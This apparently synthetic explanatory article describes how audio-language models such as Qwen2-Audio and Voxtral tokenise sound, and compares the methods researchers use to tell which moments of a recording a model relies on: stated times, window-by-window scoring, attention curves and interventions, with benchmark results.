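# Measuring which parts of a recording an audio-language model uses to answer a question

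## How these models take in sound, and what it means to use a moment of it

An audio-language model is a language model joined to an audio encoder so that it can answer written questions about a recording. A user supplies a sound file and a question, such as "What happened after the dog barked?", and the model replies in text. The reply does not show which seconds of sound the model used. The model may have used the right second, some other part of the recording, or no sound at all, because a language model can often guess a plausible answer from the wording of the question. *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya, 2026) uses the term "text dominance" for the tendency to follow the text even when the audio contains the decisive evidence.

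Researchers try to find out which parts of a recording a model uses by asking it for times, reading its internal attention, training small models on its internal vectors, or changing the sound and checking how the answer changes. The results often disagree, mostly because the methods measure different things. We can see why by following an invented 30-second clip through a model. In the clip, a dog barks from second 10 to second 15, and a door slam at second 20 lasts 0.4 seconds.

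### From sound wave to audio tokens

Many open models start from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of audio, cut into 30-second segments (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Later developers kept its encoder, the half that turns sound into vectors, and attached a language model to it.

*Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a typical model, Qwen2-Audio from Alibaba's Qwen Team, takes in sound. The software first resamples the audio to 16,000 samples per second, so a 30-second clip becomes 480,000 numbers. It then computes a mel-spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands. The grid has one column every 10 milliseconds, or 3,000 for the clip. The opening layers of the Whisper encoder turn these columns into 1,500 vectors,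 and a pooling layer at the end reduces them to 750, each standing for about 40 milliseconds of sound.

An adapter then maps the encoder's output into the space in which the language model represents words. It can be very small: Ghosh, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Flamingo Next*, use a network of two layers. The resulting vectors are the audio tokens. They correspond to no word in the vocabulary, but the language model processes them in one sequence with the text. For the example, that sequence holds a few tokens that open the user's turn, 750 audio tokens, perhaps ten tokens of question and a few more that open the reply. (Some designs feed the audio in through separate cross-attention layers instead. The models named below all use the single sequence.)

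Because the token rate is fixed, a token's position gives its time in the recording. Counting from zero, audio token *n* covers roughly the time from 0.04*n* to 0.04(*n* + 1) seconds. The barking occupies tokens 250 to 374, which is 125 tokens, or 16.7% of the audio. The slam occupies tokens 500 to 509, or 1.3%. If a model spread its attention evenly over the clip, each event would receive the same share of the attention to audio as it occupies of the tokens. A finding that 20% of that attention fell on the slam would therefore be about 15 times the even share, while 20% on the barking would be only slightly more than the even share.

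Each token corresponds only approximately to a moment in the recording. The encoder mixes information between vectors, sometimes ones that are far apart, so the token for second 4 may carry traces of the barking at second 10. Deleting the barking's 125 tokens is therefore different from silencing the barking in the sound file.

Token rates also vary, largely because long recordings take a lot of computation. At Whisper's rate of 50 vectors per second, half an hour of audio would fill 90,000 places in the sequence. *Voxtral* (2025), the report on Mistral AI's open audio models, compared 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 tokens per second. At 12.5, the model transcribed almost as accurately as at 50 and scored 1.5% higher on a set of spoken questions. At 6.25, its error rate on French speech rose by more than 1%. The developers chose 12.5, so each token covers 80 milliseconds.

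These are the open models that recur in the research:

| Model | Sound per audio token | Audio tokens for 30 s | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 40 ms | 750 | Whisper-based, 30 s window |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 40 ms | 750 | Whisper-based, 30 s windows |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 40 ms | 750 | Whisper-based, 2 s blocks |
| Qwen3-Omni | 80 ms | 375 | trained from scratch, short windows |
| Voxtral | 80 ms | 375 | Whisper-based, 30 s windows |
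| Kimi-Audio | 80 ms | 375 | Whisper features added to discrete speech tokens |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | no fixed slice | 64 | Whisper, read by learned queries |

*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) and *GigaChat Audio* (2026) describe newer designs with even coarser tokens, each covering about 160 milliseconds of audio. The door slam then spans two or three tokens, and a method that reads the model token by token can locate it to within about a sixth of a second at best.

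*Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) describes a model from the Kimi Team that represents each 80-millisecond slice of a recording in two ways. One component assigns the slice to an entry in a fixed codebook, another computes a continuous Whisper vector for it, and the model adds the two. Each sum still corresponds to a single 80-millisecond slice.

*DeSTA2.5-Audio* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places an adapter with 64 learned query vectors between the encoder and the language model. Each query can collect information from anywhere in the encoder's output, so none of the 64 resulting tokens stands for a particular moment, such as second 20. A plot of the language model's attention to those tokens therefore does not show attention over time. Finding out how the model uses second 20 requires altering the recording or tracing the queries back through the adapter. The model can also receive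 a transcript of the speech as ordinary text tokens, so the spoken words can influence the answer through the text as well as the audio.

Developers have also added explicit time cues. Normally, the only position information a language model gets is each token's place in the sequence. In *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team instead gives the audio one temporal position number for every 40 milliseconds, and Ghosh and colleagues compute each audio token's position from its timestamp. *GigaChat Audio* inserts a marker among the audio tokens every 60 seconds, either as plain text in hours, minutes and seconds or as a special timing token. These markers put part of the timing in the sequence itself, where a model could in principle copy it.

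### Attention, hidden states and logits

The language model passes the sequence through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has one vector for each token, called the token's hidden state. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and are the parts that move information between tokens. Glazer and colleagues count 1,024 heads in Qwen2-Audio, with 32 in each of its 32 layers.

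A head computes three vectors from each token's hidden state: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To update token *i*, it compares that token's query with the key of every token *j* it can reach, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values with those weights:

score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*

weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(score(*i*, *j*)) / Σₘ exp(score(*i*, *m*))

output(*i*) = Σⱼ weight(*i*, *j*) × *v*ⱼ

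Here *d* is the number of entries in each key vector, and the middle line is the softmax function. Suppose a token in the question can attend to only three audio tokens, one of silence, one of barking and one of the slam, with scores 0, 1 and 2. The softmax gives weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the three values are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the output is (0.24, 0.67), mostly slam with some barking. Each token contributes its weight times its value, so a token with a large weight adds almost nothing if its value is near zero.

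In a real model, the weights cover text as well as audio. Glazer and colleagues measure the share of attention going to sound by adding up the weights that the last token of the prompt gives to all audio tokens. If this share is 0.40 in some head, and 0.10 of the total falls on the barking, then the barking receives a quarter of the attention within the audio. Dividing that by the 16.7% of audio tokens that the barking occupies gives 1.5, a ratio that researchers call enrichment. One token gives the clip 768,000 weights, 750 in each of 1,024 heads, so any single "attention curve" depends on which weights someone chose to average.

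These language models are causal, so each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. When the audio comes before the question, the hidden states at the audio tokens are the same for every question. The model therefore has to select the relevant moment later, at the question and answer tokens.

To begin its answer, the model uses the final hidden state of the prompt's last token to compute a logit, or raw score, for every entry in its vocabulary. Qwen2.5-Omni's vocabulary has 151,643 regular tokens. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the model draws its next token from them. Researchers often skip the draw and subtract one logit from another. If "yes" has a logit of 3.2 and "no" has a logit of 1.7, the logit margin is 1.5, and "yes" is about 4.5 times as probable as "no". The margin is useful because a change to the recording can shrink it from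 1.5 to 0.2 while the printed answer stays "yes".

### Scoring an interval

When a model gives a start and end time, or a researcher derives them from its attention, the usual score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true intervals divided by the total time covered by either. If the barking runs from 10 to 15 seconds and the model places it at 12 to 16, the overlap is 3 seconds, the total is 6, and the IoU is 0.5. The mean IoU over many queries is called mIoU. *When Sounds Turn Heads* (Woo, Jeong and Chung, 2026) gives a zero when a sound is present but the model returns no interval, or none that the paper's software can parse.

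IoU penalizes small timing errors heavily when sounds are short. An answer of 20.5 to 21.0 seconds misses the slam by a tenth of a second and scores zero, the same as an answer of 3 to 4 seconds. IoU can also reward guessing if events cluster in predictable places. In *Heard but Not Said*, Shin (2026) studied descriptions of passages in music and found that passages with few instruments cluster at the openings of tracks, so always naming the opening would reach an IoU of 0.5 on 19% of them. Even after Shin balanced the test set, the best constant guess reached an IoU of 0.3 on 14.7% of the queries. A model's score should therefore be reported with the score of the best constant guess.

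### Padded windows and short blocks

Encoders differ in how much sound they process together, which affects what one audio token can contain. Whisper was trained on 30-second segments and pads anything shorter to that length. Qwen2-Audio inherits this design. *Audio Flamingo 3* (Goel, Ghosh et al., 2025) cuts longer recordings into 30-second chunks that do not overlap. Voxtral does the same, resets the position numbers at each chunk and joins the results afterwards. Such an encoder processes a sound at second 29 separately from one at second 31, so only the language model can relate them.

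Voxtral's developers tried removing the padding but kept it after the error rate on French speech rose by 0.5% without it, though English hardly changed. Padding can reduce accuracy on other tasks. When Woo and colleagues extended short clips to 30 seconds, the mean IoU of Audio Flamingo 3's stated times fell from 0.495 to 0.289. Padding also changes attention calculations, because a 2-second event fills 20% of a 10-second clip but only 6.7% of the same clip after padding.

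Other encoders limit attention to short stretches of audio, mainly so that a live system can start work before the recording ends. Qwen2.5-Omni uses 2-second blocks. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a new encoder, trained on 20 million hours of audio, with attention windows of 1 to 8 seconds. The MOSS models, another open family, can run with 4-second windows. With 2-second blocks, the encoder's attention cannot mix the barking at second 15 with the slam at second 20, so the position of an audio token shows more reliably when a sound occurred. With a 30-second window, attention can mix the two, and a token from the middle of the slam may already contain information about the earlier barking.

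Shin tested whether the difference matters, using seven models and music for which the times each instrument plays are known exactly. Each passage had one description of its state ("only piano and bass are playing") and one of a change ("the guitar drops out, leaving piano and bass"). The models judged 2-second segments, either alone or with up to 8 seconds of preceding music, and Shin measured the margin between "yes" and "no" at every position in the track. Shin then used the peak of that curve to predict where the passage was, with its true length supplied. By this measure, Qwen3-Omni, run with 1-second windows, found 11.8% of the changes without context and 26.8% with 8 seconds of context, compared with 10% for the best constant guess. Audio Flamingo 3's score on states dropped from 22.6% to 10.7% as context grew, and its score on changes did not improve.

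Shin suggests that padding hides where the audio ends, so the model judges the whole window instead of its last 2 seconds. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the models also differ in size and training. Even with the same short-window encoder, MOSS-Audio improved with context while MOSS-Music gained almost nothing.

### Four questions about one moment

Suppose a model is given the example clip and the question "What happened after the dog barked?", and it answers "A door slammed." Asking whether the model used second 20 can mean four different things, and each needs different evidence.

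A researcher can ask the model when the door slams and score the time it states. An answer of 20.0 to 20.5 seconds has an IoU of 0.8 with the true interval. This tests whether the model can put a time into words, which is a separate skill from recognizing the sound, so the model may name the slam correctly but place it at second 3. It may also score well by giving its usual answer, if the events in the test set tend to fall around that time.

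Attention weights directly show where in a recording a model attends, once the researcher has chosen which token's attention to measure. Glazer and colleagues and Shin both use the last token of the prompt. Woo and colleagues use the name of the sound in the question, such as "door slam", and subtract the attention that the same heads give to a silent recording of equal length, because heads favour some positions even in silence. In one of their recordings, the attention of a few heads in Qwen2.5-Omni peaks during a skidding sound, but the model's written answer gives a time before that sound. Even a sharp peak doesn't show whether the model used what those heads collected to produce its answer.

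A probe tests what the model's hidden states contain. It is a small model trained to predict a property, such as when an event occurs, from those hidden states. If the probe can find the slam in clips it was not trained on, the hidden states contain the timing in a form the probe can extract, but later layers may still not use it.

Only an intervention, a deliberate change to the input or to the model's internal values, can show what the model's answer depends on. The simplest is to silence the 0.4 seconds of the slam, ask the question again, and compare the logit margin of "door" over a wrong answer before and after. If the margin falls from 4.0 to 0.5, and silencing a different 0.4 seconds instead leaves it at 3.9, the model is making causal use of the slam, meaning that its answer depends on it. Glazer and colleagues replace the whole recording with silence, which tests whether the answer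 depends on the sound at all but not on which part. Woo and colleagues intervene inside the network. They block chosen attention heads from attending to an event's tokens and measure how far the model's preference for the correct interval drops. Information about the event can still affect the answer through other parts of the network, so a small drop does not mean that the event was irrelevant.

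All four answers can differ for the same clip. A model might state second 3 but attend mostly to second 20. A probe might recover the slam exactly from the same model's hidden states, yet the model might still answer "A door slammed" after the slam is removed from the clip, because doors and dogs often occur together in text.

Whether a model causally uses a sound also depends on the question. In the example, silencing the barking may not change the answer, since the question already mentions a dog and the clip contains only one other event. But correctly answering "How many seconds passed between the bark and the slam?" requires both sounds, including the moment when the barking stops.

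## Asking the model when something happened

The simplest way to test whether a model has registered when a sound occurred is to ask it. A researcher takes recordings with labelled events, asks when each event starts, and compares the answers with the labels. This requires no access to the model's internals, so it also works on closed models. However, wrong answers are hard to interpret because a model can recognize a sound and still fail to put its time into words.

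### Errors in stated start times

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Not in Sync*, asked four open models for start times: Voxtral Mini, Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and Aero-1-Audio. They scored the answers in two ways. The mean absolute error is the average distance in seconds between the stated and true start. The Temporal Bias Index (TBI) is the average of the same errors with their signs kept:

TBI = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (stated startᵢ − true startᵢ)

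*N* is the number of usable answers. A negative TBI means the model tends to place events too early. Suppose a model places one door slam 6 seconds too early and another 4 seconds too late. The TBI is −1 second, but the mean absolute error is 5 seconds. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the TBI, so a value near zero doesn't mean the answers are accurate.

On speech from TED talks, the four models had TBIs between −4.7 and −6.2 seconds. For comparison, Yao and colleagues ran PretrainedSED, a sound event detector trained on recordings with labelled times. It marks the sounds present in each short frame, and its TBI was −0.5 seconds.

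The main experiments used STARSS22, a collection of labelled recordings of real scenes. The researchers cut it into clips of 5 to 120 seconds, told each model which kinds of sound were in the clip, and asked for the earliest start of each. They had already checked which sounds each model could identify, which let them separate timing errors from failures of recognition. These are the mean absolute errors, in seconds, for sounds that the models did recognize:

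| Model | 5 s clips | 30 s clips | 60 s clips | 120 s clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Mini | 0.85 | 4.33 | 7.17 | 22.62 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.54 | 4.96 | 11.09 | 24.04 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0.55 | 2.10 | 8.23 | 23.60 |
| Aero-1-Audio | 2.18 | 6.10 | 11.23 | 25.05 |
| PretrainedSED (all sounds) | 0.20 | 1.16 | 1.72 | 2.87 |

Voxtral's error grew 26-fold as the clips became 24 times longer, roughly in proportion to their length, although Yao and colleagues describe the increase as far more than linear. As a share of clip length, Voxtral's error rose only from 17% to 19%, while Qwen2-Audio's rose from 11% to 20%. If events fell evenly across a clip, always answering with the midpoint would give an average error of a quarter of the clip's length, or 30 seconds for the longest clips. The four models did only slightly better than that. The detector's error was 2.4% of the clip's length, so the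 sound contains enough information to time the events.

The figures for long clips are unreliable. The researchers excluded answers without a usable time, which left only eight from Kimi-Audio on 120-second clips, compared with 125 from the detector. The paper's tables are also inconsistent. For Qwen2-Audio at 120 seconds, an appendix lists average errors of 14.8 and 25.6 seconds on the two parts of the dataset, but the main results list 30.8 seconds for the whole dataset. The overall average can't be higher than the larger of the two. The errors clearly grow with clip length, but their exact size is uncertain.

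The models' timing errors vary in both size and direction, so a user can't correct the answers by adding a fixed number of seconds. On 5-second clips, Qwen2-Audio's late answers were off by 1.4 to 2.1 seconds and its early ones by 0.6. On 120-second clips, its early answers were off by 25 to 32 seconds and its late ones by 3 to 5.

Yao and colleagues also tested Voxtral and Qwen2-Audio on short (under 3 seconds) and long (7 to 10 seconds) versions of nine kinds of sound. Errors were larger for the long versions in every case, by 1.1 to 3.2 seconds. The question was about when the sound started, which doesn't depend on how long it lasts, but the researchers lengthened brief sounds by looping them. A looped door closing is a series of door closings, and a model may give the time of a later one. The researchers also conclude that brief sounds are harder to locate in time than speech. That holds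 for Voxtral but not consistently for Qwen2-Audio, whose error was 0.8 seconds for short footsteps and about 3 seconds for short stretches of speech.

The last experiment varied the event's position. In 60-second clips, Voxtral's average error was 23.9 seconds for events in the first fifth of the clip, then 19.0, 14.7, 19.8 and 30.3 seconds for the later fifths. Yao and colleagues take this U-shape as a sign that the model is less certain near the ends of the clip. But it could have a simpler explanation, because a model that ignored the audio and always answered "30 seconds" would also produce a U-shape, with average errors of about 24, 12, 3, 12 and 24 seconds. That model would be about as accurate as Voxtral in the first fifth and more accurate in the rest. Qwen2-Audio's errors were instead largest in the last two fifths.

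The position results also contain an apparent mistake. In 58 of the 60 cells, the standard deviation equals the mean to every printed digit. Real data would almost never produce this, so someone probably copied or calculated the standard deviations wrongly. Without the true spread, readers can't tell which differences between positions are larger than chance would produce.

### How closed models state times

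Most studies of timing inside audio-language models use small open models, such as Qwen2-Audio (about 7 billion parameters) and Voxtral Mini (3 billion). Researchers outside the companies can't read the hidden states of closed models, but they can ask these models when something happened, and several groups did so in 2026.

*MusTBench* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked models when an instrument or voice first enters a piece of music and when it is last heard, and accepted answers within 3 seconds of the correct time. The tracks averaged almost four minutes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 60% of the entries and 71.5% of the exits right. The newer Gemini 3 Pro matched it on entries but got only 44.5% of the exits, and OpenAI's GPT Audio 1.5 got 14% of the entries and 3.5% of the exits. The open Qwen3-Omni was slightly better than any Gemini model on entries, at 62.5%, but got only 9.5% of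 the exits.

When a sound stopped more than two minutes into the track, models often wrongly gave a round time such as 120 or 180 seconds, and some gave times after the end of the recording. Kwon and colleagues conclude that some models fall back on typical times when they can't tell when the event happened. A model that does this can still answer correctly, for instance when an instrument enters near the typical time.

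In *TAG-Bench*, Dai, Shu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 systems on 1,750 recordings of speech and everyday sound, up to 20 minutes long. Each model had to list every interval that matched a description. The best system, an open model called FireRedAudio, reached a mean IoU of 0.312, and the only large commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.264. On full-sentence descriptions, Gemini scored 0.481 for one-minute clips of everyday sounds but only 0.072 for recordings averaging 17.5 minutes. The long recordings come from different sources, so length may not be the only reason for the difference.

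Models had particular trouble with repeated sounds. In 387 of the queries, the sound occurred more than once, about four times on average. Most models gave only one interval. Gemini gave the right number of intervals in only 7% of cases and too few in 82%. Its average was still 3.67, so a small share of its answers must have listed very many intervals. A model asked about barking in our clip might therefore correctly report one bark and leave out the rest.

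These scores also depend on how researchers treat answers that contain no time. Dai and colleagues count them as misses, while Yao and colleagues leave them out. This choice can change a ranking, because FireRedAudio gave no readable time in 15% of its answers and one of the weakest models gave none in 69%. It has almost no effect on Gemini's score, since only 0.1% of Gemini's answers lacked a time.

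The newest closed models in these tests are Gemini 3.6 Flash, from July 2026, and GPT RealTime 2.1. Chaubey, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTEST*, ran them on several test sets. One was Clotho-Moment, which is synthetic. Another was their own EgoSCAPE, with 700 real recordings of up to five minutes from body-worn cameras. Its queries describe either whole scenes or single sounds. The mean IoU scores were:

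| Model | Clotho-Moment | EgoSCAPE, scenes | EgoSCAPE, single sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.344 | 0.191 | 0.077 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.536 | 0.236 | 0.094 |
| GPT RealTime 2.1 | 0.056 | 0.112 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.528 | 0.280 | 0.132 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.426 | 0.215 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, fine-tuned on timing | 0.830 | 0.436 | 0.467 |

Models have made some progress. *SpotSound* (2026) measured a score of 0.325 on Clotho-Moment for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, though with a different set-up. But even Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely places a single sound correctly in a real recording, and it does no better than Qwen3-Omni, an open model whose internals researchers can study. So the inaccurate times in studies of model internals aren't just a weakness of small models.

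### Why a wrong time does not mean that the sound went unheard

*LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares recognizing a time with producing one. The researchers wrote questions about recordings of ten minutes to more than two hours and asked each question twice, once with four options and once without. They tested five closed models: three versions of Gemini and two of Qwen3.5-Omni, which comes from the same team as the benchmark. On questions about when something happened, the models' average score without options was 53% of their score with options.

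All five models were asked when the first customer testimonial begins in one ten-minute recording. Given multiple-choice options, they all chose the right one, 8:12. Without the options, none of them gave that time. Gemini 2.5 Pro quoted the testimonial's opening sentence but placed it at 4:55, and Gemini 3 Flash quoted the same sentence but placed it at 8:44. Both had evidently processed the speech at 8:12, since they quoted it correctly.

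The quotation is better evidence than the multiple-choice score. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and some options are easy to rule out. GPT-5.4 answered 41% of the benchmark's ordinary multiple-choice questions correctly without the audio. Part of the drop on timing questions therefore comes from the loss of lucky guesses.

Huang and colleagues also graded the content and timing of the open answers separately, accepting a stated time within 5 seconds of the right one. On recordings longer than half an hour, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 54% on content, but fewer than 10% of its stated times were right. Gemini 3 Flash's timing held steady as recordings got longer, but the other closed models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, got worse. Their share of correct times fell from 42% on the shortest recordings to 23% on those over an hour. The models seldom left the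 time out and usually gave a wrong one.

One reason may be that, according to *SALMONN-2* (2026), audio vectors keep the order of sounds but don't explicitly encode absolute time. In a model with 40-millisecond tokens, the door slam starts at audio token 500. To answer "20 seconds", the model has to convert that position into a time, which ordinary training on captions and transcripts doesn't necessarily teach it to do. Saying that the slam came after the barking requires only their order. The two tasks may also rely on different parts of the network. In *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*, Primus and Widmer (2026) altered the internal vectors for an event's name in three open models. They could shift the models' before-and-after judgements this way, but couldn't reliably shift the start times the models gave.

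*SALMONN-2* supplies the missing numbers by placing written times among the audio tokens, as *GigaChat Audio* does. Fine-tuning can also make stated times much more accurate, as the last two rows of the table show. Chaubey and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni on labelled timings without changing its architecture, and its score on single sounds rose from 0.084 to 0.467. This fits the idea that the original model had usable timing information but too little training in stating it. The result doesn't prove this, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights and may have taught it to pick out sounds it previously missed. The training and test data also came from the same source and labelling process, so the model could have learned where the labels tend to put the boundaries.

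Evidence from inside the models also suggests that a model can locate an event and still state the wrong time. Yao and colleagues found that a model's attention peaked at the right phrases in a talk even though it timed the talk's events badly. Woo and colleagues recovered the timing of events from attention heads when the stated times were wrong. Still, a wrong time doesn't show that the model heard the sound. To find out whether it did, researchers need a question that the model can answer without giving a number.

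### Scoring a track window by window

Shin's comparison of encoders used such a question. Its music comes from Slakh2100, a collection rendered from digital scores with a separate track for each instrument. Shin looked for places where an instrument that had played for at least 6 seconds fell silent, leaving at most four others playing for at least 3 seconds. Shin paired each of these passages with a *state* query ("only piano and bass are playing"), which a model can check from the passage alone, and a *change* query ("the guitar drops out, leaving piano and bass"), which also requires knowing what came before.

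Because both queries refer to the same seconds of the same track, a guess based on position is equally likely to be right for both. Shin removed passages in which the change was hard to hear and had a language model rephrase the queries in pairs. This left 713 pairs. Shin used 143 of them to set the details of the scoring and the other 570 to test seven open models.

Shin compared three ways of getting a time span from each model. The first was to play the whole track and ask for the start and end in seconds. The second was the window-by-window scoring already described, in which the model judges whether 2 seconds of music match the description, with or without up to 8 seconds of earlier music, and Shin measures the margin between "yes" and "no". Moving the window forward one second at a time gives a curve over the whole track. The third was to play the whole track and measure the model's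 attention to each part of it.

Shin turned each curve into a time span by starting at its peak and extending the span in both directions while the score stayed close to the maximum. This can get the length wrong even when the location is right, so Shin also calculated results using the true length. Two spans of equal length *L* whose centres are *d* seconds apart have an IoU of (*L* − *d*)/(*L* + *d*). The IoU is at least 0.5 when *d* is no more than a third of *L*, so for a 9-second passage the predicted centre has to be within 3 seconds of the true one.

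This table gives the percentage of passages found with an IoU of at least 0.5. The four middle columns use window-by-window scoring with the true length supplied. The last column uses times the models generated directly.

| Model | State, no earlier music | State, 8 s earlier | Change, no earlier music | Change, 8 s earlier | Stated times, state / change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 27.9 | 21.9 | 11.9 | 16.5 | 1.1 / 1.1 |
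| Qwen3-Omni | 24.2 | 26.5 | 11.8 | 26.8 | 4.2 / 2.5 |
| MOSS-Audio | 25.6 | 20.4 | 16.0 | 21.1 | 3.0 / 1.9 |
| MOSS-Music | 20.9 | 14.2 | 16.0 | 16.8 | 7.2 / 4.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.5 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 8.8 | track too long |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22.6 | 10.7 | 15.6 | 10.4 | 0.7 / 0.4 |
| Music Flamingo | 23.2 | 13.5 | 18.4 | 9.5 | 1.2 / 0.9 |
| Best constant span | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.8 / 9.8 |

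The bottom row is the best constant guess, a stricter comparison than a random one because Shin chose it with knowledge of the answers.

When the models stated times, none beat that guess. Most models' answers depended mainly on the form of the query. They gave an opening passage for a state and one near the middle of the track for a change. MOSS-Music did somewhat better than its score indicates. The centres of its answers fell inside the right passage four times as often as they would by chance, but its spans were only about a second long, too short for a good IoU.

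With window-by-window scoring and no earlier music, every model beat the constant guess on state queries. The comparison with stated times isn't entirely fair, because window scoring used the true length. Without the true length, and at a lower IoU threshold of 0.3, all seven models still beat the best constant guess on state queries, scoring 18% to 25% against 14.7%.

Adding 8 seconds of earlier music helped Qwen3-Omni, Qwen2.5-Omni and MOSS-Audio on change queries. It did not meaningfully help the three models with padded encoders, and it lowered their scores on states. With the earlier music, Qwen3-Omni found changes as often as states, as one would expect if it compares the passage with what came before. Some models beat the constant guess on changes even without earlier music, probably because each change query also names the instruments that remain.

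### Checking that the answers depend on the query and the sound

A high score could arise for reasons other than a match between description and music, so Shin added three controls.

A model might respond to some striking passage in the track regardless of the question. To test this, Shin scored the curve for one query against the correct span for a different query on the same track. The hit rate dropped to nearly zero, so the curves depend on the query.

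Each curve also has a peak even if nothing in the track fits the description, so Shin tried descriptions taken from other tracks. The hit rate again fell to nearly zero, and in all but three comparisons the "yes" margin was lower than for the true description. The margin therefore gives some indication of whether the track contains the described passage.

To test stated times and attention, Shin cut the track into 2-second pieces and shuffled them. A model that bases its answer on the audio should then give a different answer, because the passage is now scattered across the track. In four models, most stated times stayed exactly the same, so those unchanged answers can't have depended on where the sounds were. Shuffling wouldn't test window-by-window scoring, which treats each window separately.

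The padded models gave suspiciously high scores to windows at the beginning of a track, so Shin excluded the first 8 seconds for all models after seeing those results. None of the correct passages begin there, so the exclusion removes only wrong answers and may slightly favour window scoring.

The test also covers only synthetic music and the presence or absence of instruments. Even when given the true length, no model found more than 28% of the passages. The models have a limited ability to verify a moment.

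### Verifying a moment is different from finding it

In window-by-window scoring, the researcher searches the recording. For a four-minute track, Shin's procedure involves asking the model roughly 230 separate questions and taking the window with the highest score. For each question, the model only has to judge a few seconds of audio. When asked for a time, the same model receives the whole track at once, which is 6,000 audio tokens at 40 milliseconds each. It has to find the relevant tokens and then state their position in seconds, and it could fail at either step.

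Shin therefore concludes that stated times understate the models' ability to verify what a passage contains, but not their ability to locate it. A model that scores well on isolated windows can recognize "only piano and bass" when it hears it, but may not use that passage to answer a question about the full track.

The scores also depend on how the answer is read. When Shin used the models' written "yes" or "no" for each window instead of the margin, the score for states halved and the score for changes fell below that of the constant guess. This happened because margins of 3.1 and 0.4 both become "yes", so the written answers no longer show which window fits best. Dropping the question and measuring the probability the model assigned to the description itself did no better than the constant guess.

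Attention can help locate the moment without asking the model for a time or doing the search for it. Shin took the attention from the last token of the prompt to the audio, averaged over all heads in the last third of the layers. Shin then measured how much more attention fell inside the correct passage than outside it, and subtracted the same difference for another query on the same track. Without this subtraction, a passage that attracts attention for any query would look like a success.

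Only Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni showed a reliable excess, and it was only 0.02 to 0.06 standard deviations. Predicting the passage from the attention peak did worse than the constant guess. But when Shin shuffled the track, the attention moved with the music to its new position. These two models therefore attend slightly more to sounds that match the query, wherever they are, but too weakly for the average over all heads to reveal the right passage. Averaging can also hide a few heads that follow the sound closely among many that don't.

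## Reading attention across the recording

An attention curve shows how much of a model's attention each moment of a recording receives. It requires no training or labels, but it needs the model's internal weights, which rules out closed models. The researcher also has to make several choices that can move the peak of the curve to a different time, so Shin's curve is only one of those the same models could have produced.

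### How to make the curve

Suppose the question about our 30-second clip is "When does the door slam?" The researcher first chooses the token whose attention to measure.

The audio tokens' own attention is a poor guide to which sounds the model uses to answer, because these tokens come before the question and their attention is the same whatever the user asks. Adding up their attention also favours early sounds, because more audio tokens can attend to them. If each of the 750 audio tokens spread its attention evenly over itself and the audio tokens before it, the first token would collect 7.2 and the last only 0.0013. *Steering Where to Listen* (Lin and Lee, 2026) avoids this problem by counting only the attention that text tokens give to audio tokens.

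Researchers often read attention from the last token of the prompt, since it can draw on the whole question. Woo and colleagues instead use the event's name. Primus and Widmer found that in all three models they studied, information about an event's location becomes concentrated at the tokens of its name in the intermediate layers, which supports this choice. The words before the name, such as "When does the", are less useful because the model processes them without access to the name.

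A third option is to read attention from a token that the model generates, such as the "20" in "20 seconds". This shows where the model attends as it writes the time, though by then it can also attend to its own earlier words.

Next, the researcher chooses layers and heads. Lin and Lee used the later half of the layers, and including all layers made their localization about 5% less accurate. But they measured how attention changed when they altered the model's hidden states, so the same layers may not be best for ordinary attention.

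The researcher then combines the chosen heads and rescales the result so that the audio tokens add up to one. For a looking token *i* and an audio token *j*, the simplest version is:

curve(*j*) = Σₕ weightₕ(*i*, *j*) / Σₕ Σₘ weightₕ(*i*, *m*)

Here *h* runs over the chosen heads and *m* over all audio tokens. A second version rescales each head separately before averaging, so that every head has equal weight. Woo and colleagues rescale this way, leaving out the first two audio positions, and then subtract the attention to silence.

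The last step is to convert token positions to seconds. With 40-millisecond tokens, a peak at token 505 corresponds to 20.2 seconds, during the slam. If the recording is padded, the researcher also has to discard any peak after the real audio ends.

### How an average can hide the right head

Suppose one layer has 32 heads. One puts 60% of its audio attention on the slam and spreads the rest evenly. The other 31 don't focus on the slam. Each puts 20% of its audio attention on the first 0.4 seconds of the clip, because heads often attend more to the beginning, and spreads the remaining 80% evenly.

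| Share of audio attention | First 0.4 s | Slam (0.4 s) |
|---|---|---|
| The one head that follows the slam | 0.5% | 60% |
| Each of the other 31 heads | 20% | 1.1% |
| Average of the 32 heads | 19.4% | 2.9% |

The average curve peaks at the start of the clip, even though one head attends almost entirely to the slam. If the researcher averages over 1,024 heads instead and the other 1,023 all behave like the 31, the slam's share falls to 1.1%, less than the 1.3% it would get if attention were spread evenly over the clip.

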